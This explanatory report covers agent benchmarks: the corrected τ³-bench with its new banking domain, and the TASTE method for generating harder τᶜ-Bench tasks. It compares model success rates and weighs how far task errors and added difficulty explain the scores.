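Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many came from the Amazon team behind τ-bench Verified, and others came from users of the benchmark, including Anthropic. The corrections replaced incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and tightened the scoring criteria. According to Future AGI, they also fixed impossible constraints and added instructions for what the customer should do if the first request fails. Scores from before and after the corrections aren't directly comparable, even for domains with the same name.

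The release also added a banking domain, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and some of its tools appear only in those documents. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in all, about 97 of them in banking.

| Domains | Best or typical results | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, retail, telecom | Leading models routinely above 80% | Spring 2026 |
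| Banking | 25.5% on average, 9.3% in all four runs (GPT-5.2) | March 2026 |
| Banking | 37.4% on average | May 2026 |

The first two rows come from Sierra and the third from Barres, the lead developer of τ²-bench. Several stronger models have come out since May, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

The best agents have little room left to improve in the older domains. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 99.3% in telecom. In retail, a scorer that wrongly fails even a few percent of good runs can produce differences as large as those between leading models. Benchmark errors matter more as scores rise because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

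Banking scores have far more room to rise, but they need the same scrutiny. GPT-5.2 completed only about 40% of the banking tasks even when testers gave it the documents it needed. Sierra concludes that agents struggle to understand and act on the information as well as to find it. That is plausible, but errors in the tasks themselves may also explain some of the failures. Such errors can go uncorrected for a long time. τ-bench had been public for about 18 months before Cuadron and colleagues published corrections to its airline and retail tasks.

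### Generating harder tasks with TASTE

Keren and colleagues developed TASTE, a method that generates tasks automatically, because the leading models were approaching the limit of τ²-bench. People who write tasks usually start with a story and then work out which tools it requires, which tends to produce many tasks with similar combinations of tools. TASTE instead starts with a sequence of tools and builds a story around it.

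A small statistical model proposes the sequences one tool at a time, based on the previous two tools:

P(next tool) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T

S⁺ is how often the tool followed those two in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is how often it did so in implausible ones. λ controls how strongly the model avoids implausible patterns, such as changing a reservation after canceling it, and T controls how strongly it favors the highest-scoring tools. Gemini 3 Flash judges each proposed sequence, and the program updates the counts. After 3,000 rounds, 86.7% of the airline sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% for tools chosen at random. Because the model learned from an LLM judge's verdicts, these percentages measure agreement with a judge and don't show that real customers would need such sequences.

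The program then draws 2,000 sequences for each domain, groups similar ones and takes the most central sequence from each group. Swapping one flight-search tool for another counts as a small difference, and swapping a read for a write as a large one. A language model turns each chosen sequence into a story with customer instructions and records. To check that the task is solvable, an agent attempts it given the correct calls as hints, but shuffled and with some details missing. Finally, another model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vague or uncooperative or by adding misleading records, and the agent checks again that it is solvable.

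The result is τᶜ-Bench, which has the same number of tasks per domain as τ²-bench and up to about twice the variety of tool combinations. It cost $725 to generate. The table compares success rates on the corrected τ²-bench tasks and the new tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer.

| Agent | Airline, τ² | Airline, τᶜ | Retail, τ² | Retail, τᶜ | Telecom, τ² | Telecom, τᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
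| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% | 88% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% | 92% | 59% | 55% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% | 67% | 54% | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% | 41% | 47% | 47% | 53% | 48% |

Gemini and Claude had the same score on the old airline tasks but were 30 points apart on the new ones. The ranking also depended on which model played the customer. With GPT-5.2 in that role, Gemini scored highest of the five agents tested on the new airline tasks, at 56%.

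Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on the older tasks often reflect saturation, not robust ability. Their results only partly support this, because the new tasks require more varied combinations of tools and also have more difficult customers and misleading records. The final step, which added these difficulties, by itself lowered success rates on airline and retail tasks by 36% to 55%. Much of the drop may therefore come from the added difficulties, not from unfamiliar combinations of tools. But difficult customers can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of step lowered success rates by 29% to 41% in AppWorld, which has no simulated user.

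The checks on the new tasks are better at finding impossible tasks than ambiguous ones. Keren and colleagues tested their checking agent on tasks with known faults, and it rejected all 8 invalid airline tasks. They also read all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found every one valid, so those failures belonged to the agents. But when an agent reaches the expected result with hints, this shows that the result is possible, not that it is the only acceptable one. A task with two acceptable outcomes would usually produce both passes and failures, so it wouldn't appear among the 15. Making the simulated customers vaguer increases the risk of such tasks, and their mixed results would look like brittleness.
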